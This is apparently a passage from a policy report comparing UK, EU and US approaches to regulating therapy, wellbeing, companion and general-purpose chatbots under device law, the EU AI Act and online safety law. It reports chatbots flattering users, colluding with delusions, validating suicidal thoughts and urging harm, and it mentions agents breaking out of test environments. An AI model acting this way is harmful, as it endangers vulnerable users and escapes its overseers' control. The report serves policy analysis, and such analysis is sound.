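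Yara AI, another therapy chatbot, closed in 2025 although no rule forced it to, and its users lost their app just as Ash's did. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that it closed because its co-founder, Joe Braidwood, had come to think it unsafe. In Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), Braidwood says that AI becomes "dangerous", and not merely inadequate, once someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out.

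When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it limited early access to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*). The company confirmed that the UK and EU would have to wait for further compliance work, according to Pye's *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026). The law firm Clyde & Co thought the product might well change OpenAI's legal position. Its *ChatGPT Health* (2026) observes that nobody had seen models like ChatGPT as intended for medical use, but that some would say ChatGPT Health is.

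Device law may not be the main reason for the delay, though. Euronews (2026) pointed to stricter rules on both health and data. Notebookcheck pointed only to the rules on health data, which would naturally be an obstacle for a product that reads medical records. OpenAI has also become more cautious about other countries. In January people in Canada or Australia could join the waiting list, but the full launch in July was for the United States only, and this had not changed by November, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reports plans to support more kinds of device but gives no date for any other country.

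Europeans have meanwhile kept asking ordinary ChatGPT about their health, as Notebookcheck reports of users in Germany. They lack some of the protections that OpenAI built for the health product, such as extra encryption for connected records and a promise not to train its models on conversations that draw on those records. Supporters of exclusion can reasonably call it perverse that the more cautious product, labelled for health, is unavailable in Europe while ordinary ChatGPT remains available.

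### Whether regulation moves people to unregulated chatbots

The displacement argument is a generalisation from such cases. On this view, stricter rules make people less safe because they drive out apps that clinicians helped to design, and the users move to general-purpose chatbots that nobody designed for people in distress.

The cases support the beginning of this chain better than the end. Ash left Britain for regulatory reasons, but the reports of its departure don't include how many British users it had or whether they turned to ChatGPT, another app, a friend or nothing else. The same information is missing for Woebot. Even if most of these users moved to ChatGPT, they were not necessarily worse off, because its replies might be better or worse than those of the app they had lost.

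A survey could settle some of this. Slingshot withdrew Ash from Britain on a known date, so researchers could ask former users there what they did next and compare their wellbeing with that of people in other countries who still have the app. The comparison would be imperfect because the countries' health services differ, but it would be much better than the anecdotes both sides now rely on.

Only 29% of the chatbot users in Mental Health UK's poll had used a dedicated platform. Most had turned to unregulated general-purpose chatbots without any push from regulators. This suggests that closing every dedicated app could displace at most that 29%.

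A deeper problem with using displacement to defend exclusion is that people can move from regulated therapy apps to unregulated general-purpose models only because device law covers the apps and not the models. Concern about displacement could justify lighter rules for therapy apps, or rules that also cover general-purpose models, but it is a much weaker argument for the present arrangement. Participants in the MHRA's workshop also expected strict safeguards to send users to general-purpose models, and they concluded that unregulated models should stop giving medical advice.

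The known harms also weigh against this view. UK Parliament POST's *AI and mental healthcare* (2025), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, reports that every case of severe harm its research identified came from the unintended use of general companion chatbots, and none from apps made for mental health. More people may use companion chatbots, and journalists may follow them more closely, so the finding doesn't establish that they are more dangerous per conversation. But it makes it harder to argue that the products outside device law can safely stay there.

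Supporters of exclusion still have a serious argument about the consequences of regulation. If device law applied to ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to certify it, withdraw it or stop it from discussing symptoms and treatment. Withdrawal seems unlikely in markets as large as the EU and the UK. Certification would be slow and expensive, with no precedent for a product this broad. The cheapest option would be to have the model answer any mention of depression with a helpline number. Some users would ring it, but others would go elsewhere, perhaps to an open-source model on their own computer, where no company could see the conversation or improve the replies.

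## The view that device law can be extended if it is rewritten

Reformers agree with Gilbert and colleagues that software affecting people's health needs outside checks, and with Alison Darcy of Woebot that the present checks suit language models badly. They would keep device law and rewrite the parts that work poorly for AI. In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), ai@cam argues that a country can both regulate AI and innovate with it, since much of the innovation people hope for depends on institutions they trust to evaluate it.

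The main British plan comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA launched in September 2025. Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye doctor and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 patients, clinicians and members of the public.

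### Rules written for products that stay the same

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the National Commission concluded that regulators had largely designed current approaches for products that change little and can be judged reliably in one examination. AI products, by contrast, may change quickly and perform differently from one setting to another, and their results also depend on the data, staff and organisations around them. For example, a manufacturer might test a therapy app on adults with moderate depression referred by a clinic, and then sell it to anyone with a phone.

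Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that regulation had been set up on four assumptions, which AI would significantly change. The first was that development takes a very long time. A new medicine takes many years to reach the market, but AI products are developed much faster.

HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the National Commission's research disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more done on surveillance after release. People who are unhappy with the rules have more reason to respond, so these figures are better evidence of demand for reform than of how often the rules fail.

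The diagnosis is convincing, but it explains only part of the difficulty with chatbots. If OpenAI never changed ChatGPT again, an assessor could examine a stable product, but it would still have no stated medical purpose, and users would still turn to it when distressed. Reform can address this only if it changes what counts as a device.

### What the National Commission would change

The National Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make it clearer when the law covers software and AI products. A clearer definition would help companies work out their obligations, but it would not necessarily bring more chatbots under the law. It might include any chatbot that gives individual replies about a user's symptoms, or it might confirm that a general-purpose assistant is not a device, however people use it.

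The MHRA read device law more narrowly in its recent guidance on ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The agency confirmed that products intended only to transcribe or summarise a clinical conversation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices under the current framework. It advised users to think carefully about what they need for safe deployment. A hospital can act on that advice, but it is of little use to someone using a chatbot on their own.

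The National Commission was concerned about Class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. Many AI products are in this class, so regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The Commission thought some of these products might need more than self-registration before release, and wanted classification to consider both clinical risk and how a product changes over its life. For a therapy app in Class I, this could mean that someone outside the company looks at the evidence before patients use it.

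Staged authorisation would let a manufacturer release a product in limited conditions before it has all the evidence for full approval. A therapy app might begin in a few NHS talking-therapy services, where staff could watch for deterioration and the manufacturer could collect results. This would answer part of Darcy's complaint about cost, because a small company could earn some income while gathering evidence. But early users would take a risk that full assessment is meant to reduce, so their safety would depend heavily on how closely staff supervise them.

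The National Commission also wanted the MHRA to be able to authorise certain changes in advance, so that a manufacturer could update a model without seeking authorisation again. It recommended more regular reports on how AI devices perform, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Fines might have made a difference to the app with the "AI Doctor", against which Gilbert's group found no sign of enforcement, but they would not affect a chatbot outside the definition of a medical device, because its maker would have no device duties to breach.

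### Chatbots that people use without a health service

MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes the commission's remit as software and AI-enabled medical devices, and wider matters such as accountability, clinical practice and organisational governance. The official announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, illustrates AI in healthcare with tools that detect strokes and skin cancers and with voice technology that saves clinicians time. In each example, a health service chooses the product and a professional uses it.

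Several of the recommendations depend on that arrangement. Under the National Commission's "shared-responsibility model", manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would have distinct duties. A contract between manufacturer and provider would record who controls which risks. Providers would use a toolkit to judge whether they were ready to deploy a product, and those that could show readiness would host products under staged authorisation. Patients could seek redress if their care fell below a reasonable standard.

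A person who opens a companion app at home has no healthcare provider involved. Nobody has checked whether the household is ready for the product, and the only contract is the terms of service. If the chatbot replies badly to a message about suicide, the user may struggle to show that they were receiving "care".

The counselling profession's response to the report also treats AI as part of a service. BACP's *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026) welcomes the recommendations as covering mental health, and quotes its chief experience officer, Ben Kay, as saying technology should "strengthen and complement human care and not replace it". Yet most of the chatbot users in Mind's survey had used one instead of seeking formal support, so they had no human care for the technology to complement.

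Reformers can reply that much of the plan would work without a provider. Advance approval of changes, performance reports and fines all apply to the manufacturer. The company behind a consumer chatbot may also know more about how it is used than a hospital does. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many of its users had conversations about suicide. Staged release could also be adapted. A company might first admit a limited number of adults, employ clinicians to review conversations with the users' consent, and open the app to others only if the results were good enough.

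That reply works for therapy apps and perhaps for wellbeing chatbots. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, which already has hundreds of millions of users. A regulator can hardly require a cautious first stage for such a product now, although it could require one for a new health feature or model.

### The government's response

The government accepted the whole package within a month. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out initial next steps for each. The first results are due soon:

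- By the end of December 2026, the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices.
- In 2027, it is to begin consulting on how to qualify and classify them, which was the National Commission's first recommendation.
- By spring 2027, the government is to publish a full plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.

Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) adds that the government will "explore" staged authorisation, with close supervision in the NHS while more evidence is gathered, which is a weaker commitment than setting a date. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports a further commitment to improve routes to redress and to share the benefits of healthcare AI fairly, including with underserved communities.

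For general-purpose chatbots, the consultation on qualification matters most. By accepting the recommendation, the government has agreed to reconsider what counts as a device, but it has not committed to an answer. Technology companies, charities and clinicians will presumably argue for different ones.

The MHRA can publish guidance on its own authority, but only to interpret existing law. The UK MDR sets the definition of a device and the classification rules, so changing either would require amending the regulations. Ministers can do this through secondary legislation under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, without a new Act of Parliament. New fines would also need a basis in legislation.

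Even secondary legislation can be slow. The MHRA consulted on a broad reform of device law in autumn 2021, and new rules on post-market surveillance, the first major part of that reform, took effect in June 2025. If the MHRA consulted on a definition in 2027 and moved at the same pace, the definition would take effect in about 2030. The MHRA may move faster this time because ministers have already endorsed the recommendations, but the chatbots in use by then will be several generations newer than today's.

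Northern Ireland complicates the plan further. In *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), the MHRA promises a coordinated, UK-wide approach. Westminster can amend the UK MDR for Great Britain, but the EU MDR sets the definition and classes for Northern Ireland. If Great Britain alone decided that supportive chatbots were devices, a developer could not use a CE mark to sell one in Great Britain, because a notified body would have no device to certify. For anything above Class I, the developer would need a British approved body and would have to decide whether the market justified the cost. Slingshot AI's withdrawal of Ash suggests that some developers would leave the market.

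### The AI in Mental Health Airlock

While the legal changes are pending, the MHRA is testing methods on real products through its AI Airlock. In this regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a product's difficulties together before the regulator settles its approach. The third phase, which opened for applications alongside the government's response, covers monitoring after release. Denniston described it in Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) as an early sign of the change he had recommended.

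The AI in Mental Health Airlock, which opened on 23 November 2026, expands this programme in a single field. The MHRA runs it with NICE's HTA Lab, where NICE can try new ways of evaluating technologies without affecting its live decisions. The scheme is part of the second phase of a digital mental health programme that began in 2023 with money from Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research.

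Both bodies are involved because approval and NHS adoption raise different questions. The MHRA needs to know whether a device is safe and performs as its manufacturer says, while NICE needs to know whether it is worth the NHS's money compared with existing care. A manufacturer may satisfy one body and fail the other, or have to run two studies when one well-designed study would have been enough. The scheme is meant to identify gaps in regulation, evidence and health technology assessment, and to suggest proportionate ways to fill them, with help from clinicians and people who have lived with mental illness.

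The MHRA invites applications from innovators in digital mental health technology, and mentions therapeutic AI support and virtual-reality therapy that uses AI. That description is broad enough to include a therapy app or a wellbeing chatbot whose legal status is uncertain. A general-purpose assistant is a poor match, because its developer does not offer it as a mental-health technology.

Such a developer also has little reason to volunteer. OpenAI would weaken its position that ChatGPT has no medical purpose if it entered a scheme for mental-health technologies, and it would gain help with an approval it does not currently need. A separate health product would be a more natural candidate. Regulators may therefore learn much more from the sandbox about dedicated mental-health platforms than about the general-purpose chatbots that most people use.

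An earlier Airlock report, MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, indicates what to expect. It came out of a one-day workshop on how manufacturers should define and validate the use of an AI device, and ends with suggestions for manufacturers. Such suggestions can improve guidance, but they do not change anyone's legal duties.

### Adding chatbots to the EU's list of non-medical products

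The EU already has a way to apply device rules to products with no medical purpose. Annex XVI of the EU MDR lists six groups of such products, including coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment, hair-removal lasers and machines that stimulate the brain through the skull. These products carry risks like those of medical devices even when people use them for cosmetic reasons or out of curiosity.

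Under Article 1(5), the European Commission may add a group of non-medical products to the list if they resemble medical devices in their characteristics and risks and if adding them would protect people's health and safety. It does so by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within a few months.

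A wellbeing chatbot would meet the test of resemblance fairly easily, since it may reply much as a therapy app does and can miss the same signs of suicidal intent. A companion app is harder to compare with a medical device because most of its conversations may not be about health, although the severe harms that Parliament's science office found all involved general companion chatbots. The comparison is weakest for a general-purpose assistant, since it shares only one of its many uses with a therapy app.

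Recital 19, which says that wellbeing software is not a medical device, would not prevent the addition, because the EU MDR also applies to the products in Annex XVI even though they are not medical devices.

Brain stimulators are the nearest precedent in Annex XVI, because they act on the mind of a person who may have no illness. Everything now on that list touches, enters or sends energy into the body, so a chatbot would be the first product there to work only through language. But Article 1(5) does not require physical contact. MDCG (2025), the EU guidance on AI in devices from the coordination group of national device authorities, also covers Annex XVI products, so an AI system can in principle be part of one.

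An AI company would probably challenge the addition in court. EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and the company could argue that applying device rules to conversation is a political choice for the Parliament and the Council. The European Commission would answer that the Parliament and the Council made that choice when they wrote a risk-based test into Article 1(5). That answer is reasonable if the addition covers a narrow group of products that resemble therapy apps, but much weaker if it covers every chatbot that can discuss sadness.

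How much the new entry covered would depend on its wording. Most existing entries describe what the product is intended to do, such as reduce fat or stimulate the brain. An entry for "software intended to give emotional support through conversation" would follow that pattern and cover Ash and many companion apps. It might also cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI's claim to offer "a supportive space" is much closer to a claim of emotional support than to a claim of treatment. However, OpenAI could delete the phrase, and a companion app could describe itself as entertainment. Coverage would still depend on the manufacturer's intention, but a company would have to give up more of its advertising to avoid being covered.

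If a chatbot were listed in Annex XVI, Article 61 would require its maker to show that it is safe and performs as intended. The maker would not have to show a clinical benefit, as the maker of a medical device does. This suits a chatbot that is marketed for company or comfort, with no claim about depression.

The safety test for Annex XVI products, however, is demanding. An assessor can weigh a medical device's risks against its benefit to patients, but Annex I allows an Annex XVI product either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. A therapy app that helps many people and occasionally harms one might pass the ordinary test, whereas a wellbeing chatbot with the same record would have no medical benefit to weigh against the harm.

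The addition would also not take effect immediately, because device rules apply to an Annex XVI group only after the European Commission has adopted common specifications, the detailed requirements for that group. The EU adopted the present list in April 2017, and its specifications began to apply in June 2023.

If the addition to Annex XVI went through, it would normally apply in Northern Ireland, and it could also affect Great Britain through app stores that treat the UK as a single market. The older directives behind the UK MDR had no equivalent of Annex XVI, so the EU's list could be shaping Great Britain's chatbot market before its own consultation had finished.

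### Deciding a product's status under Article 4

In 2023, Frost suggested using Article 4 for ChatGPT. The article lets the European Commission decide whether a particular product, or a whole category, meets the definition of a medical device. The Commission must do so if a member state makes a properly reasoned request, and it may also act on its own initiative. In either case, it must first consult the coordination group of national authorities.

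This would be quicker than changing the law, and it would prevent the same chatbot from being a device in Germany and an ordinary app in Ireland. It would be especially useful for borderline products, such as a companion platform that promotes therapist characters or a wellbeing chatbot whose maker says it was built for therapy.

But Article 4 gives the European Commission no power to alter the definition. To rule that a product is a device, the Commission would still need to find a medical purpose in what the manufacturer had said or implied, and for a general-purpose assistant it might well find none. Those who think such assistants are already devices would then face a formal decision against them, whereas the question is now unsettled. That may be one reason for a member state to ask first about an app with strong evidence of a therapeutic purpose.

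### The proposed revision of the EU MDR

The European Commission proposed a wider revision of the EU MDR on 16 December 2025. Its main aim is to simplify the system and reduce its cost, after years of complaints about slow certification. Among other changes, it would end the fixed five-year limit on certificates, put some software in lower risk classes and move medical devices to a part of the EU AI Act where most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would not apply to them directly. The Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal becomes law.

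These changes would mostly benefit companies whose products are already devices. A small maker of therapy apps might find certification cheaper, which would address some of the concern about access. None of the three would make a chatbot with no medical purpose into a device. The EU proposal and the British plan therefore both focus on making the system work better for AI products within it, but they differ on low-risk software. The National Commission wants more scrutiny of some Class I products, while the European Commission wants more products to qualify for lower classes.

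### The FDA's two axes of risk

The US FDA is considering a way of grading risk that might suit chatbots better than a list of product types. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 describes a "possible two-axis framework" for devices that use generative AI. The first axis is how independently a function acts, and it runs from non-directive information through information that directs action and supervised action to fully autonomous action (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, 2026). A chatbot that only reflects a user's feelings back would be low on the first axis but could be high on the second if the user were suicidal, so the framework would capture a danger that a test of autonomy alone would miss. Functions for patients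 may also need stronger controls than those for clinicians, because lay users are less able to recognise errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). That resembles the National Commission's staged authorisation, but the American plan is at an earlier stage. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, contains 26 questions and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for its ideas (FDA Law Blog, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The framework would also grade only products that are already devices, so it would not cover a general-purpose assistant with no medical purpose.

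## The view that supportive chatbots need rules of their own

Rewriting device law mainly helps with products that count as medical devices. Some lawyers, psychologists and parliamentarians think the worse harm comes from chatbots that may never count as devices, and that it arises from the conversation itself and the relationship a user forms with the chatbot over time. They want legal duties for any chatbot that behaves in certain ways, whatever its maker says it is for.

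The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026), an informal group of MPs and peers, wrote in May that the greatest risks in mental-health AI come from systems that the public use as if they were therapists but that fall just outside device regulation. One of its witnesses, the clinical psychologist Dame Til Wykes, said that chatbots collude with delusions, validate suicidal thoughts and flatter users where a therapist would use judgement. In her data, models instructed to behave like therapists did so only about 45% of the time, which was no better than generic chatbots and sometimes worse.

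That result supports rules that apply regardless of a chatbot's label, because instructing the model to act as a therapist changed its replies so little. But it is weaker evidence about the products device law is meant for, because it comes from a general model given an instruction rather than a therapy app that a company has developed and tested for years.

### Why the relationship matters

Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, an article in the Italian *BioLaw Journal*, compare a chatbot with a friend who happens to be a therapist. When a conversation between friends turns into something like treatment, both notice the change, and the therapist takes on professional duties. A chatbot can move from a joke about work to advice on panic attacks in a single message without signalling the change, and the user gets none of the safeguards that would come with professional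 care.

Andrew McStay, a professor of technology and society at Bangor University, traces the problem to what he calls emulated empathy. A chatbot can detect and respond to a person's emotional state, but it does not share the feeling or take responsibility for the person, and companies design it to look as though it does. In *Intimate Functionality* (2026), McStay argues that emulated empathy is a property of design rather than a type of app, so any assistant tuned to sound warm will have it.

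His evidence comes from a 2025 survey of British teenagers that he ran with Vian Bakir. They screened 1,279 people aged 13 to 18 and found that 79% had used an AI companion. Of those users, 78% had used ChatGPT. The most common reason for using one was to get advice. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

A rule for products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the use in this survey. Serious harm appears to be limited to a minority. Two-thirds of the teenagers said AI had no effect on their friendships, and 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with it, though 7% of such a large group is still a lot of teenagers. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) also describes children and adults turning to chatbots for companionship.

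### A functional test for AI companions

Gennari and Palmieri propose that regulators look at what a chatbot does in practice, how people can be expected to use it and what risks follow. The manufacturer's stated purpose would still count, but it would no longer settle the matter. They offer five indicators:

- The chatbot responds to messages about distress, anxiety, depression, trauma or self-harm with tailored guidance, reassurance or suggestions.
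- It sustains a dialogue that resembles counselling, for example by reframing a problem or teaching ways to cope.
- It adapts to earlier conversations, to personal data or to the user's apparent state of mind.
- The provider could reasonably foresee that people will rely on it instead of professional support, or alongside it.
- Minors, people in distress or others in vulnerable situations use it or are likely to.

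A chatbot that met some combination of the five, not necessarily all of them, would be presumed to need health-related scrutiny and, where appropriate, assessment as a medical device. Gennari and Palmieri also want providers of companion chatbots with no medical function to be held responsible for psychological harm, so their proposal calls for oversight outside device law as well as a route into it.

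They do not say how the indicators would sort different kinds of product. A therapy app would meet all five, but this would change nothing because its maker already claims a medical purpose. The test would matter most for a wellbeing chatbot such as Ash, which can hold much the same conversations as a therapy app but whose maker claims no medical purpose. Among companion apps, one that remembers a user's troubles and coaches them through bad nights would meet the test, but a character in a fantasy game that gives a helpline number whenever a user mentions self-harm probably would not.

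General-purpose assistants are the difficult case. ChatGPT arguably meets every indicator: OpenAI has trained it to answer people in crisis with calming exercises, it can draw on earlier conversations, and the company publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Yet Gennari and Palmieri insist that not every companion should be a medical device, and do not say how many indicators are enough or which matter most. A regulator could give the most weight to sustained counselling, which would exclude an assistant that mostly answers questions about recipes. But the test classifies the product as a whole, and the same assistant may counsel one user every night and help another with a spreadsheet.

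It is also unclear how the test would become law. Gennari and Palmieri suggest that a national judge could refer a doubtful case to the EU's Court of Justice, which might then adopt their criteria. To do so, the court would have to move away from its earlier decisions on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

Consumer law offers a more immediate route. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities judge marketing aimed at a vulnerable group by that group's characteristics, so a disclaimer deep in the terms of service may not offset the impression an app gives to lonely users. Gennari and Palmieri are also encouraged by the European Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, and by American jury verdicts against social media companies. Those cases show that a company can be liable for its design's effects on people, although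 rules for online platforms do not always fit a private conversation with a chatbot.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act already imposes some duties that do not depend on a medical purpose. It regulates both AI systems, such as companion apps, and the general-purpose models they are built on. The Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu explains how these duties apply to chatbots for therapy or emotional support.

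Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans companies from selling a system that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or one that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The ban applies whether distortion is the system's "objective, or the effect", so a provider cannot avoid it by showing that it meant no harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them into harmful behaviour.

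Many of the failures Wykes described would be hard to fit into this ban. A chatbot that agrees with an adult's delusion may do great damage without exploiting anything in the legal sense, and grief is not obviously a "social or economic situation". Someone who sued over a death would also have to show that the chatbot's behaviour caused it, although the EU's new product liability directive lets a judge presume the causal link when proving it is extremely difficult for technical reasons.

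The duty to disclose is much broader. Under Article 50, providers must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the guidelines, a statement at the start of each conversation is one way to do this, but people in distress, or at risk of becoming attached to the chatbot, may need reminders as the conversation continues.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data, with some exemptions for open-source models, but these duties do little for someone in distress. More relevant duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice that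 accompanies the Act, those risks may include risks to public mental health, and serious incidents include serious harm to a person's mental health.

This part of the Act may be the most useful for general-purpose assistants, because it covers developers that make no medical claim. Gennari and Palmieri want the Commission to designate further models when they are used in companion apps, for instance where many of the users are teenagers. But the Commission can designate only models, not the systems built on them. A small company that rents a model and adds a flirtatious character with a long memory provides only a system, and the model's developer may know little about the product.

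### How device law decides who is high-risk

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A medical device that is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, is high-risk if it needs a third-party conformity assessment. Its provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its data, keep automatic logs, provide for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security.

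A chatbot that falls outside device law is therefore usually exempt from these duties too. Suppose two companies build on the same model. The first sells an app to treat depression and needs a notified body, so it has to satisfy both the EU MDR and the high-risk rules. The second sells a "friend who is always there" to users who may be just as ill, but its system-level duties are little more than avoiding the banned practices and telling users that the friend is a machine. Even a therapy app would fall outside the high-risk rules if it were a Class I device, because its manufacturer could assess it without a notified body.

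Systems meant to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, can also be classed as high-risk. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice might qualify on this basis, but one that infers sadness from typed words would not.

The duties begin at different times. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices by a year.

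| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative and exploitative systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026) |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices that need third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Until August 2028, the two companies differ only in their obligations under device law. After that, their obligations will differ more, unless the proposed revision of the EU MDR first exempts devices from most of the high-risk rules.

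### How far British online-safety law reaches

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the nearest equivalent is the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The Online Safety Act covers search services and services on which users share content with each other (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). These services must deal with illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, protect children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

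A chatbot can fall outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases for its answers and cannot generate pornography, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). Most therapy apps and wellbeing chatbots would probably meet all three conditions, as would a simple companion app, but a platform where users publish characters for one another might not. ChatGPT can search the web, which may make it a search service, but in *The Era of Answer Engines* Ofcom declined to say whether any particular AI search tool is one.

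None of these conditions concerns distress. A developer could bring a companion app under the Act by adding web search, or take the app back out by removing it, without changing what the chatbot tells a suicidal user. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) therefore recommended extending the Act to all types of AI companion.

Parliament has since done part of this. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* says that a new section 216A lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, to reduce the risk of harm from illegal content or from the use of AI to commit priority offences. Companies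 that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10% of their global revenue.

The power can cover a wide range of services but only a narrow range of harms. A message that encourages suicide may be illegal, but a chatbot that tells a lonely man his family does not understand him, or agrees that his neighbours are watching him, is probably breaking no criminal law. The power also has no effect until ministers make regulations, and Woodhouse's October 2026 overview still lists only user-to-user and search services as within the Act's scope.

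RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the House of Lords voted in March 2026 to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, while the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the final Act as containing both a criminal offence and the new power. Both apply to prohibited content rather than to harmful relationships between users and chatbots.

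In June 2026 the government came closer to regulating the relationship when it announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. The plan would do nothing for adults. McStay thinks the restriction on other chatbots could be valuable, but nobody has yet defined an intimate functionality. If the term means sexual role-play, the restriction will miss teenagers who treat ChatGPT as a confidant. If it means emotional support, companies' lawyers will argue that their products fall just outside it.

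McStay recommends starting from a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. Its 29 recommendations on emulated empathy include explaining the limits of that empathy to new users, watching for early signs of dependency and steering people in distress towards human help. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he has an interest in its success, and he concedes that it will have little effect until regulators refer to it in codes or guidance.

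### Product safety and the calls for testing before release

General product law is of limited use for requiring that chatbots be tested. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set safety requirements for products in the UK, but it defines a product as a tangible item. Ministers can therefore set requirements for a talking teddy bear but not for a chatbot on a child's phone, even if both run on the same model. Gennari and Palmieri doubt how well the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies to software with no physical form, or to harms such as emotional dependency.

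This may explain why the most specific demand in Parliament concerns toys. Mortimer reported in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (27 November 2026) that 52 MPs and peers wanted AI chatbot toys taken off the market until they were proved safe. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The same principle would apply just as well to companion apps, but the signatories asked for it only for toys.

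The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026, calling for a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). That approach could cover both the developer of a model and the small company that builds a companion chatbot on it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British AI law. Among them, companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents, and the government lacks powers to halt a deployment. The report is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and its examples of recent problems are agents that broke out of test environments. A law on that basis would probably cover the model behind ChatGPT but could easily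 miss a companion app built on an older, weaker model, even though that app could also keep a lonely person talking all night.

### American state laws

Several American states already have laws that regulate chatbots by what they do. The strictest, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, forbids companies to provide therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. However, Gennari and Palmieri note that a chatbot for companionship or general emotional reflection may fall outside the Act if the company does not present it as offering mental-health advice or treatment.

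California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. Operators must also give periodic reminders to users they know to be minors and protect them from sexual material. A person harmed by a violation can sue for damages. Gennari and Palmieri point out that companies have a reason not to find out their users' ages, because the stronger protections apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor.

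New York requires recurring reminders that the user is talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion. McStay regards this as a disclosure of emulated empathy, though New York does not call it that.

No penalties seem to have been reported under any of the three laws so far, so it is too early to know whether companies comply or whether users benefit. The annual reports that California's operators start filing in 2027 should provide the first systematic information.

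### Notices and protocols without proof of benefit

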